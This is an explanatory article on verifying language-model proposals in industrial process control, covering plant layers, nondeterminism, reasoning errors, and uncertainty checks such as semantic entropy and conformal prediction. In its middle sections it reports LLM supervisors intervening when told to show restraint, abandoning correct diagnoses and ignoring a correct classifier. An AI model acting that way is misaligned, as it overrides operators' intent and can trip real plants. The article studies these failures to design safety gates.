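# Verifying the reliability and safety of language-model reasoning in industrial control

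## How plants are controlled and where a language model enters

An industrial control system keeps a physical process, such as a distillation column, a boiler or a bottling line, within the conditions its engineers intended. Instruments measure the process, and computers compare the measurements with target values and adjust valves, pumps and heaters to reduce the difference. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards agency NIST, classes these systems as "operational technology", which means programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

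Since about 2023, engineers have been trying large language models (LLMs) in and around these systems. An LLM is a neural network trained on text that produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually by sampling from a probability distribution. It can take in an alarm list, a written procedure and a row of measurements together and return a suggested action in words, numbers or program code. Here, a proposal is a suggestion that has not yet been executed, and verification means checking it before it moves equipment. How much checking a proposal needs depends on where it enters the plant's several existing layers of control, because some layers will stop a bad instruction and others will carry it out exactly.

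### The layers of a plant

Sensors and actuators are at the bottom of the control hierarchy and work continuously. For example, a level sensor converts the height of liquid in a tank into an electrical signal, and a pump produces flow in response to a signal. A programmable logic controller (PLC) connects the two. It is an industrial computer that reads its inputs, executes a fixed program and writes its outputs, commonly repeating this cycle many times a second. Large continuous plants often use a distributed control system, which spreads the same work over many controllers and gives operators one interface to all of them.

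The commonest thing for such a controller to run is a PID loop. The loop has a setpoint, the target value it tries to hold, and computes the error e as setpoint minus measurement. Its output to the valve or pump is

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

where engineers choose the three constants when they tune the loop. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term keeps pushing until a lasting offset disappears, and the derivative term damps fast changes. Nothing in the formula tests whether the setpoint is a sensible one. Loops of this kind make up the regulatory layer, which works on a scale of seconds or less.

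Above it, the supervisory layer chooses the setpoints and operating modes. In many plants model-predictive control (MPC) does part of this work. An MPC controller holds a mathematical model of the process and uses it to predict the next stretch of time, say N steps. It then searches for the sequence of moves that minimises a cost such as

Σ (predicted value − target)² + λ·Σ (change in control move)²

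while keeping every predicted value and every move inside stated limits. It applies only the first move, measures the plant again and repeats the whole calculation, typically every few seconds or minutes. Unlike PID, MPC has the limits inside the calculation, though they are worth only as much as the model. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, point out that historical data can stop representing a plant after design changes, fouling or ageing, and that collecting new data may mean stopping production. They place a further layer on top, economic optimisation, which works over hours or days.

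Operators work across all of this. They watch trends, acknowledge alarms, change setpoints and take over when the process leaves its normal state, usually with minutes to act. Theirs is the workload that vendors of AI assistants most want to reduce. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) reports that Colin Hams of Honeywell, a control-system maker, told a users' conference that an operator can supervise hundreds of variables in steady running but can actively follow only three to five during a startup or an upset. Manual interventions at those times can rise from a few an hour to hundreds. These are a supplier's figures, offered in a sales setting, but startups and upsets are when an LLM's help would be most welcome and hardest to check.

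### The safety instrumented system

A hazardous plant also has a safety instrumented system (SIS), which takes no part in production. It has its own sensors, logic and final devices, such as a shut-off valve. When a measurement reaches a hazardous limit, the SIS drives the plant to a safe state, often within seconds. Its value comes from being separate, because a wrong setpoint, a failed PLC or a confused operator should not affect it.

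Engineers rate each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For "low-demand" functions, which are needed no more than about once a year, the international standard IEC 61508 defines the level by the average probability that the function fails when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | fails between 1 time in 100 and 1 in 10 |
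| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

These figures apply only when demands on the SIS are rare, so an LLM or any other supervisor placed above it has to keep them rare. Suppose a tank approaches overflow once in ten years and its high-level trip has a failure probability of 0.005, which is SIL 2. The expected rate of overflow is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years. If a new supervisor pushes the level up to the trip once a month, the expected rate rises to 12 × 0.005 = 0.06 a year, or about once in 17 years, even though the trip itself is unchanged. Strictly, monthly demands take the function out of the low-demand class, so it needs a different measure.

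### Where a proposal can enter

In *When control meets large language models* (2026), Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues divide the uses of LLMs in control engineering into indirect ones, such as summarising literature or drafting simulation code, and direct ones, where the model helps to design or run a controller. The least intrusive way to use an LLM in a running plant is as an adviser. Its text appears on a screen and affects the equipment only if a person acts on it.

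*Hybrid AI and LLM-Enabled Agent-Based Real-Time Decision Support Architecture* (González-Potes, Martínez-Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month deployment of an LLM-based adviser in a working beverage plant. The plant cleans its pipes and vessels in place with a timed sequence of rinses, alkali, acid and sanitiser. Rule-based software computed the alarms and process states, while an LLM answered operators' free-form questions about the same data. The existing control logic was unchanged, and the LLM could not operate the valves. The system monitored 24 cleaning runs, and the team analysed three of them in detail, chosen to show a normal run, an early warning and a run with several deviations. The median numerical error in the audited answers was below 3%, but a median does not show how large the worst errors were. The team presents the study as a test of feasibility and makes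 no statistical claims.

Commercial products have started from the same position. In March Honeywell (2026) launched Experion Operations Assistant, which uses language models to analyse plant data and warn operators of impending trouble. In pilots at companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies, the warnings came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would have. Honeywell published no rate of false or missed warnings alongside that figure, so it doesn't show how reliable the warnings are. In July Emerson (2026) announced five AI agents for power and water plants. One looks for the reason a steam turbine's startup sequence has stalled, and in an early deployment it found the unmet condition in seconds. Emerson states that the agents act only with human approval and that operators "retain full control".

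This caution extends beyond language models. In November 2026, the chemical company Evonik described a system in use at Marl and Antwerp whose models learned from more than a million simulated operating scenarios. Evonik does not present it as an LLM. The software recommends efficient operating points on a dashboard, but the operator still makes the final decision. In its first applications, steam consumption per unit of product fell by around 6%.

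An LLM that writes setpoints has a much shorter path to the equipment. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, give the arrangement a mathematical form. At certain moments t₁, t₂, … the LLM returns a set of parameters θ: setpoints, limits or controller gains. Between two such moments a fast controller computes its output from the current plant state x and the last parameters received,

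u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(tₖ)) for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁

The inner loop runs in milliseconds and the outer one in seconds to minutes, so if a call to the LLM fails or times out, the old setpoint stays in force even if it no longer suits the plant. Because the LLM takes time to compute an answer, the answer is based on measurements that are out of date by the time it arrives.

Du and Chan also show how the fast controller can limit the effect of LLM errors. If its output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the parameters, an LLM error of size δ changes that output by at most L·δ. A loop that tolerates bounded disturbances will then keep the plant in a band around its target, and the band widens with the size of the error and the time between LLM calls. They call this a design template rather than a theorem because each real system has to justify the assumptions, including a probabilistic bound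 on the LLM's error. Even when the assumptions hold, stability does not guarantee safety, because a stable level loop will follow a setpoint above the rim of the tank. Rejecting such a setpoint requires a gate, a mechanism between the LLM and the plant that accepts or rejects each proposal.

Most work on using LLMs to write setpoints is still research. For instance, *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) pairs a supervisory agent with a safety gate on a benchmark distillation column. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026), in *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, reviewed manufacturing studies up to August 2026. They found LLMs promising for slower supervisory planning, but found that controllers built on an LLM alone had not yet matched purpose-trained ones where timing is strict and safety is at stake.

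The closest industrial example is probably a trial at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. The petrochemicals company Borouge announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept for "AI-powered autonomous operations" with Honeywell in a live production environment. Based on the trial, it projected an efficiency gain of up to 20%. In June Honeywell (2026) introduced the underlying platform, Experion Cognition, which it says makes both recommendations and automated decisions, with commercial release due in the third quarter. Borouge was then still assessing whether to extend it across its sites. Neither company has specified which setpoints, if any, the software could change without an operator, or whether a language model's output ever changed them.

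Hams's account of the same product also bears on another role, planning fault recovery. When a pump trips or a valve sticks, someone has to produce a sequence of steps, such as isolating a line, starting the standby pump and reducing the feed. An LLM could write that sequence during the emergency, but Honeywell uses a small language model to prepare instructions in advance. According to Control Global, the model converts the plant's written procedures into automated work instructions, and process experts verify each one before operators can use it. "We're not generating this on the fly at runtime," Hams said, citing the risk of hallucination, or plausible but false output. The AI software also runs separately from the deterministic control layer. However, the system can still take some closed-loop action, such as replacing the reading of a drifting sensor with a calculated value. Any loop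 that uses the reading will then act on the calculated value, so the substitution needs as much care as a new setpoint.

Laboratory systems go further and let the model plan while the equipment runs. In a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) built prototypes in which LLM agents plan production tasks and react to events. The agents interact with the machines through a digital twin, a simulation of a particular plant that is kept current with the plant's measurements. The twin supplies the current state and a defined set of functions that the LLM's output can call. Xia lists the continued need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions as a limitation of the design. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (2026) calls direct deployment in safety-critical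 environments unacceptable. It proposes a validation step based on the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows how the pipes, valves and sensors are connected.

In the last role, programmer, the LLM writes PLC code, which goes through engineering tools, a compiler, a reviewer and any tests the plant requires before it reaches the equipment. Siemens sells an agent that works inside TIA Portal, the software in which engineers program its controllers, and reports pilots at more than 100 companies in 19 countries. The agent writes the code, evaluates it against the project's requirements, revises it and then presents it to an engineer for review. Its self-evaluation is useful but not independent, since an agent that misreads a requirement while writing the code can misread it again while checking. The main advantage of this role is that engineers have time to review the program,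 rather than having to approve it during an emergency. Once an engineer has loaded it, the LLM is no longer involved, and the PLC executes the same instructions on every cycle, including any mistakes.

### Repeatability, correctness and safety

Given the same inputs and stored values, that PLC program produces the same outputs. Control engineers are used to this repeatability, which the LLM usually lacks. Du and Chan treat an LLM's output as a draw from a probability distribution because identical prompts can yield different answers.

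Repeatability, correctness and safety are separate properties. An output is correct if it does what the task asked for. It is safe if it keeps the plant inside its operating envelope, the set of states and actions that engineers have declared acceptable. A controller that always opens the feed valve fully, whatever the level, is repeatable but will overflow the tank. If two standby pumps are both adequate, a planner that sometimes picks one and sometimes the other is unrepeatable but may be safe. Running a pump at full speed is a correct response to an instruction to fill a tank as fast as possible, but it can be dangerous. Shutting everything down fails the production task and is often safe, though not if one of the stopped pumps was cooling a reactor.

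A test for one of these properties is therefore poor evidence for the others. A hundred identical answers to the same prompt show that the model is repeatable under that prompt, but they are not evidence about the state of the water.

A small tank is enough to try out the different checks. It has a cross-section of 2 m² and a water level of 2.8 m, which must not exceed 3.0 m. Water flows out at 0.4 m³ per minute, and a pump can supply 0 to 1.0 m³ per minute. An LLM in the supervisory layer reads these values and proposes an inflow of 0.9 m³ per minute. The pump can deliver that, and the flow loop beneath the LLM would hold it accurately. Whether the plant should accept the proposal depends on the tank's cross-section, level, limit and outflow, and on how long the pump would run before a person or another system checked the level again.

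## Why a model's control decisions vary or go wrong

The LLM in the tank example might propose an inflow of 0.4 m³ per minute instead of 0.9 if it received the same readings again. This would match the outflow and keep the level constant instead of letting it rise towards the limit. Some of this variation is deliberate, because LLMs normally pick their words by a random draw. The rest comes from differences in the servers that run the model, the companies that host it and the text that surrounds the readings.

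### Random sampling

To produce each token, an LLM computes a score zᵢ for every candidate in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

and draws one token according to them. T is the temperature. Suppose that after "0." the token "4" scores one unit higher than "9" and nothing else is in contention. At T = 1 the draw gives "9" about 27% of the time, and at T = 0.3 about 3% of the time. At T = 0 the software skips the draw and takes the highest score. A related setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens before the draw.

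In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace how one such draw leads to a different action. The model computes the next token from text that now includes the chosen one. Other software converts the finished text into an action, and the result becomes part of the next prompt. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so restarting it from the same seed reproduces them if the model, the prompt and the numerical computation are also the same.

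Christian Rosenthal's *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* measured how much sampling temperature matters in a control task. An LLM, NVIDIA's Nemotron, set the composition targets of a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Rosenthal tested all 45 combinations of five temperatures, three top-p values and three reasoning settings (off, or on with a budget of 1,024 or 4,096 tokens), running each with 5 seeds. Reasoning here means the intermediate working that the model writes before its answer. The score was the gap between actual and specified composition, added up over the run, and the pass mark was 0.01.

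With reasoning off, the error stayed close to zero at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Performance dropped sharply at 0.8 and became unstable at 1.0, but turning reasoning on with the larger budget restored it. Rosenthal chose 0.3, well below the temperature where performance dropped, and increased the number of seeds at that setting to ten. The mean error was 0.000000575, and all ten runs agreed to seven significant figures.

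Those results come from one model and one scenario at the column's normal operating point, so the safe range of temperatures could differ for other models or conditions. Five seeds are also too few to reliably reveal occasional failures. A setting that fails in 5% of runs has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing all five.

Rosenthal used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at temperature 1.0 for the main experiments. Runs with the same seed did not follow identical trajectories, so Rosenthal compared whole distributions of runs instead of pairing runs by seed.

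### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but hosted models still give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

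Given the same input, an LLM can propose different control actions for a plant depending on how many other people are using the service. The server processes several users' requests together as a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The routines that compute the LLM's answer choose an order of addition to suit the batch size, and a different order can change how the result is rounded. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that answers vary because thousands of processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, since these routines give identical results when they run again on identical inputs.

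To see how often this happens, the lab sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab substituted routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with them, or 42 after some optimisation.

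Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's token choices when it processed sequences one at a time and in batches of 32. The top choice changed in 62 of 32,640 cases (0.19%), all of them near-ties between the two leading tokens. Repeating the unbatched run changed nothing. In a comparison of number formats on a second processor, the coarsest 16-bit format produced 320 changes and a finer one produced 45. Using 32-bit arithmetic produced none but required roughly twice the memory and computation.

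If the changes were independent, a rate of 0.19% per token would give a 100-token answer about a one-in-six chance of containing at least one. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the small model's answers differed somewhere between single and batched running. Most such differences are probably harmless rewordings. In a control proposal, though, the model can assign nearly equal probabilities to two digits or two pumps, and server load then determines which one appears in the answer.

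Testing for the effect can also mislead. In one configuration, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no numerical disturbance with sequences of 512 tokens at any batch size, but with 384 tokens they found it in more than half of the steps in batches of 8 or 16. An engineer who tested only the longer sequences would wrongly conclude that the system was repeatable.

### Settings and versions the plant does not control

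Plants that rent a model from a hosting company depend on that company to apply the settings they send. Rosenthal turned reasoning off in requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the host's software ignored the setting and the responses still contained reasoning. If a host instead silently left reasoning off, it could make a stable supervisor unstable, since reasoning was what made temperature 1.0 usable for Nemotron. The plant's own configuration file would still look correct.

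The model behind a name can also change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites OpenAI's warning that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI offers a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps users track such changes. The fingerprint helps with investigations, but it comes with the answer, so software has to compare it with the expected value before using the model's proposal. Hydari and Iqbal add that a seed usually cannot remove variation caused by a managed service's hardware, routing or model version.

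Updates also make earlier tests less reliable. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists regressions after updates among the common faults of deployed systems, meaning that behaviour that was stable in one version becomes unstable in the next. Rosenthal used models with published weights partly because anyone can keep a copy and rerun the same version, whereas the owner of a closed model can withdraw or change it.

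### What the prompt says and leaves out

Even with the model and server fixed, small changes in a prompt's wording, format or order can alter the answer when the meaning is the same, as Vinay notes from general studies of LLMs. Wording can also be ambiguous, as in Rosenthal's control work, where the original prompt told the LLM to minimise the accumulated error but did not define the error. This could mean holding the column at its specification, as intended, or keeping the target close to wherever the column had gone.

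The prompt could be read in two ways. At one operating point, after a 20% rise in feed flow, the LLM followed the second reading in 6 of 10 runs and moved the target to follow the product as the product drifted away from specification. Rosenthal then added one clarifying instruction and changed nothing else. The failure disappeared in all ten new runs, and the median error fell from 6.40 to 0.126. The new runs were also numerically identical, even though the temperature was still 1.0, so much of the apparent randomness had come from the ambiguous prompt. The evidence for this fix comes from only one model so far.

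The plant data given to a model can matter as much as its instructions. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, put LLMs in charge of setpoints on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. In nine runs, the plant had to change the grade of its product, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 received a summary that listed the requested and measured grades as separate numbers. In three of these runs, the model took no action, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points away from the requested composition.

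Alhazmi then added the difference between the two numbers to the summary, in the same layout as the safety margins. The model could already have calculated this difference from the original summary. With the difference included, Sonnet-5 switched on the necessary control loops in all nine runs, and the offset fell to 0.2 points in the three that had failed. The summary is in effect part of the controller, so changes to it should get the same testing as other changes to the controller.

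### Errors of physical reasoning

A model can give the same answer every time and still base it on incorrect physics. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested this with two small laboratory heaters, one continuously cooled by a fan. An LLM had to set each heater's power to keep their average temperature at a setpoint. Other LLM-based agents checked each proposal and asked for corrections.

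The temperature T of such a heater follows an energy balance,

m·c·dT/dt = P − U·A·(T − Tₐ) − ε·σ·A·(T⁴ − Tₐ⁴)

where m·c is the heat needed to warm it by one degree, P is the electrical power and Tₐ is the temperature of the room. The last two terms are the heat lost to the air and by radiation. In one published example the model multiplied 0.291 W by 30 s to get 8.73 J and went straight on to a temperature rise, as if no heat escaped. In another it gave both heaters 0.25 W without regard to their different temperatures, which overheated the one that was already hotter.

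In a third example, the model included heat losses but calculated the whole interval in a single step. Losses grow as the heater warms, so an accurate calculation needs many small steps. The model also made an arithmetic error in its last line, where it divided 20.69 by 2 and added 293.15 but gave the result as 312.3 K instead of 303.5 K.

Such errors grow with the length of the forecast. The LLM's predicted temperature differed from a proper solution of the equation by 0.09 K after 3 seconds, 1.51 K after 15 and 3.31 K after 30. The prediction rose almost linearly, by about 0.4 K every 3 seconds, while the correct temperature rose by about 0.06 K over the same interval. A calculation that leaves out the losses would give roughly this result.

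Vyas and Mercangöz describe the LLM's control as similar to that of a conventional PID controller. Their error figures, averaged over time, are less flattering:

| Controller | Hardware | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not reported | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | not reported | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | not reported | 2.12 |

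GPT-3.5's error was about a third larger than PID's on the real heaters and three times as large in simulation. GPT-4o, the more capable model, did worse than GPT-3.5 in simulation.

Slow responses added to these problems. On the hardware, the LLM system took an average of 34 seconds to settle on an action, and at most 73. The heaters stayed on during that time, so the temperatures no longer matched those the LLM was reasoning about. According to Vyas and Mercangöz, this mismatch caused more rounds of correction, which added further delay. In the simulation, where they paused the plant during planning, the average was 12 seconds. Du and Chan likewise see a place for LLMs as direct controllers only on slow plants that tolerate delay, and describe the models' competence as real but uneven.

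However, these models are old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4o from 2024, so their arithmetic errors are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Even in newer publications, the best model tested is sometimes an old one. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) ranks the reasoning of four models as temperature controllers, with GPT-4o at the top. The reasoning ranges from "hallucinated physics" in Gemma-3 1B to explanations that take stability into account.

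Alhazmi's chemical-plant study is probably the closest equivalent with current models, though it tests supervisory decisions rather than temperature forecasts. It covers GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Sonnet-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, with 39 simulated 48-hour runs for each of the four configurations. The LLMs could query an exact simulation of the plant, so they did not have to solve equations by hand.

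The results are much better than those from the heaters. Only 3 of the 156 LLM runs ended in an automatic shutdown, compared with 15 of 39 for the basic control loops alone. But a script of nine simple rules had no shutdowns, and neither did the plant's full conventional control system, which also produced more. The LLMs' clearest advantage over the script was in diagnosis. At high effort, Sonnet-5's final diagnosis was right in 26 runs, compared with 3 for the script.

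The remaining errors were errors of judgement. In 60 of the runs, the right course was to do nothing, because the basic control loops would absorb the disturbance. The LLMs intervened in 40 of these, even though they had been urged to show restraint and given an exact six-hour forecast of how the plant would behave without intervention. They also abandoned correct diagnoses. Sonnet-5 at high effort named the true cause at some point in 33 of its 39 runs but kept that diagnosis in only 22.

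### Why unseen scenarios are harder

An unseen scenario is a fault, a combination of faults or an operating condition that was absent from the system's design, prompts and tests. LLMs can sometimes handle unseen scenarios better than other controllers. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) compared agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with a reinforcement-learning controller, which learns by trial and error, on a simulated wheat field. The controller was trained on one year's weather in South Dakota. When the year, location and soil changed, the LLM agents adapted better and used far less water and fertiliser, despite having no training on the task.

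That is an advantage of a model with broad general knowledge. But many books describe wheat, and what they say still applies when it is grown in a new place. A wheat grower also has days to notice a mistake, while a fault in a particular industrial plant may depend on facts that no book contains.

The simplest reason a control decision goes wrong is that the model lacks knowledge of the plant. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a temperature setpoint that is numerically valid but unreachable because the cooling system is already working at its limit. Reducing throughput would be better, but an LLM can suggest that only if its prompt shows that the cooling has no capacity left. Similarly, if debris has partly blocked the tank's outlet and the prompt still gives the usual outflow of 0.4 m³ per minute, a correct calculation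 will produce an unsafe inflow.

A model can also misdiagnose a fault that resembles a more familiar one, because the available facts then suggest the wrong cause. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, the composition of a feed changed just as production increased. At low effort, Sonnet-5 diagnosed a sticking valve and adjusted the levels of several vessels before turning on the control loops that addressed the real cause. The plant shut down after 11.6 hours. At high effort under the same conditions, it identified the composition problem and kept the plant running. This single pair of runs illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often extra reasoning would help.

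There are also too many combinations of simultaneous faults to prepare for each one. Twenty known faults can form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Alhazmi applied fixed responses to simulated upsets, without an LLM, and showed that the remedy for one fault may not work when a second is present. Cutting production by a quarter kept the plant running in every case of lost feed but in only 36% of the combined upsets. Switching on the plant's override loops, which reduce production as pressure nears its limit, worked in all of them. The cause of an upset may therefore matter less if a general protective response is available.

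Finally, a controller's own actions change the readings it receives next. As the distillation column drifted, each lowering of the target made the next poor reading look more normal. Alhazmi describes another case, in which the feed composition was fluctuating and the basic loops could have handled it, but GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault and made five changes within six hours. Each change was acceptable by itself, but together they caused a large swing in the liquid levels downstream, and one vessel drained until the plant shut down. By then the LLM was responding to an upset that its own earlier changes had caused.

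Testing a model one question at a time will miss weaknesses that appear only over successive control cycles. Rosenthal initially chose a smaller Nemotron model, with 49 billion parameters, and quick single-answer trials did not reveal its weakness. Over successive control cycles, its accumulated error reached 1.234, while two larger models given the same prompt scored 0.000.

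## Estimating uncertainty from repeated answers and second models

An LLM that responds to the same alarm in different ways is hard to test, but the differences can help estimate its uncertainty. If the inflow it proposes for the tank changes from one run to the next, the prompt and readings were not enough to determine the answer, and a gate can treat the change as a reason to stop. This check is useful only if wrong proposals vary more between runs than right ones.

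### Self-consistency and semantic entropy

The simplest version of this check is self-consistency. Software sends the same prompt several times with the temperature above zero and computes the share of answers that match the most common one. Wang and colleagues published the method in 2023 to improve accuracy by returning the most common answer. Engineers have since used this share to measure confidence, accepting answers with high agreement and sending those with low agreement to a person or a stronger model.

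Suppose ten runs on one high-level alarm produce six proposals to close the feed valve, three to reduce the feed and one to increase it. The agreement is 0.6, and it would still be 0.6 if the other four proposals were all different. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, also takes account of how the minority answers are spread. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) sets out the steps: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning and compute the entropy of the groups,

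H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. For this alarm,

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If the four minority answers all differed from each other, H would be 1.23, and if all ten answers differed, it would be 2.30. Ten identical answers give H = 0, even if all ten are wrong.

Grouping answers requires a rule for which ones count as the same. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a common rule for text, that two answers match if each implies the other. This works for "close the feed valve" and "shut off the feed". It works less well for inflows of 0.40 and 0.41, which are different statements but practically the same action. A plant therefore also has to choose a numerical tolerance.

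Entropy also does not measure how dangerous the proposed actions are. Nine proposals to close the valve and one to open it fully give H = 0.33, while ten proposals spread over three safe actions can score 0.90. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), which concerns responses to computer attacks, compares the predicted outcomes of the sampled actions instead of their wording and abstains when they conflict. Doing the same in a plant would require a model of the process.

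### How well agreement predicts errors

Most measurements come from question answering. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on four models 8,000 times on 200 questions. When an agent took at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs on the same question, it was right 82–87% of the time, and when it took four or more, it was right 41–65% of the time. Mehta also tried accepting an answer only when three runs agreed. The accepted answers were right 87–88% of the time, but 38–46% of the questions went unanswered.

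Such warnings are often scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Mehta's consistency measures scored 0.62–0.78. Tan and colleagues drew 15 extra samples for each question to separate errors where the answers varied from errors where every sample repeated the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on the varying errors but 0.36–0.54 on the repeated ones, which is no better than guessing. Larger models made fewer varying errors but as many repeated ones, or slightly more. As models improve, repetition may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

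Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Agreement among a model's repeated answers correlated only weakly with correctness (0.20 to 0.59). GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the science cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate. These are 2025 models, but a smaller check on three newer Claude models found the same overconfidence in the most capable one.

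The same failure occurs in process diagnosis. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven current models on data from the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant that Alhazmi used. In one published example, Qwen 3.8 named the wrong fault, gave the same answer when Kim repeated the prompt, and did not change it after a specialist classifier supplied the right one. A gate that only compared the first two answers would have accepted the diagnosis.

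The best measurement on a physical system comes from *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026). Bahi and Masrur simulated a rural electricity network in which one program forecasts loads, a second estimates voltages and a small language model sets battery power and cuts in renewable output every 15 minutes. They injected errors into the messages of all three and compared ways of detecting them. The repeated-answer check used five samples from the language model and five separately trained copies of each of the other two programs. The alternative was a neural network that took as input the mismatches between the messages, the meters and a simple electrical model.

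The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give roughly 0.04.

| Check | Forecasts | Voltage estimates | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.689 |
| Repeated answers with tolerances | 0.956 | 0.826 | 0.705 |
| Physics-based check | 0.856 | 0.967 | 0.905 |

Repetition did worst on actions, the most important outputs for a gate to check. When the forecast in the prompt was false, all five samples relied on it and reproduced the same bad action. The high score on forecasts also overstates how well repetition works, because an injected error affected one forecaster but not the five copies. When the forecaster made its own load errors, the copies tended to share them, and the check flagged only 19.4%. The physics-based check also did poorly, flagging 26.9%.

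Bahi and Masrur then let each check trigger corrections in the running simulation. Without protection, 37.7 faulty actions per run reached the network. Repeated answers reduced this to 0.3 and the physics-based check reduced it to zero, but 16 test days were too few to show a statistically significant difference between the two. The language model had only 0.83 million parameters and was trained from scratch on this one task, so a commercial LLM may fail in other ways.

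Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, using four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task. *GraphACM* (2026) advises against authorising consequential actions on the basis of consistent behaviour alone.

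### Conformal prediction

Neither agreement nor entropy has a natural cut-off. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues described in a 2005 book, sets one using past cases whose right answer is known. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) gives the general form of the method for language models. For plant alarms, the method works as follows.

Engineers first choose a score S(x, y) that is high when action y seems a poor answer to alarm x. One choice is 1 minus the share of sampled answers that propose y. They compute this score for the correct action in each of n past alarms and sort the results. If they will tolerate an error rate α, the threshold τ is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 19 past alarms and α = 0.1, this is the 18th smallest. For a new alarm the method returns every action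 that scores no more than the threshold,

C(x) = {y : S(x, y) ≤ τ}

In the earlier example, closing the valve scores 0.4, reducing the feed 0.7 and increasing it 0.9. If τ is 0.75, the set contains the first two actions, so the gate refers the choice to an operator. If the set contained only one action, the gate could pass that action to the next check.

The guarantee is that the set contains the correct action y* with probability

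P(y* ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

This holds however bad the LLM is, because a poor model produces larger sets and more questions for the operator. But a strict limit needs a lot of data. The rule needs at least 9 past alarms with known correct responses for α = 0.1 and at least 999 for α = 0.001, and few plants have recorded that many serious faults.

Most of the evidence that LLM planners can use such sets comes from robotics. *CoFineLLM* (2025) follows Ren and colleagues' 2023 procedure, which scores each past mission by the planner's worst error over all its steps, so the guarantee applies to a whole plan instead of a single action. For exam-style questions, *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) accepts the LLM's answer when the set is no larger than a chosen cut-off. Raising the cut-off sends fewer questions to people, but accuracy falls towards the model's ordinary level.

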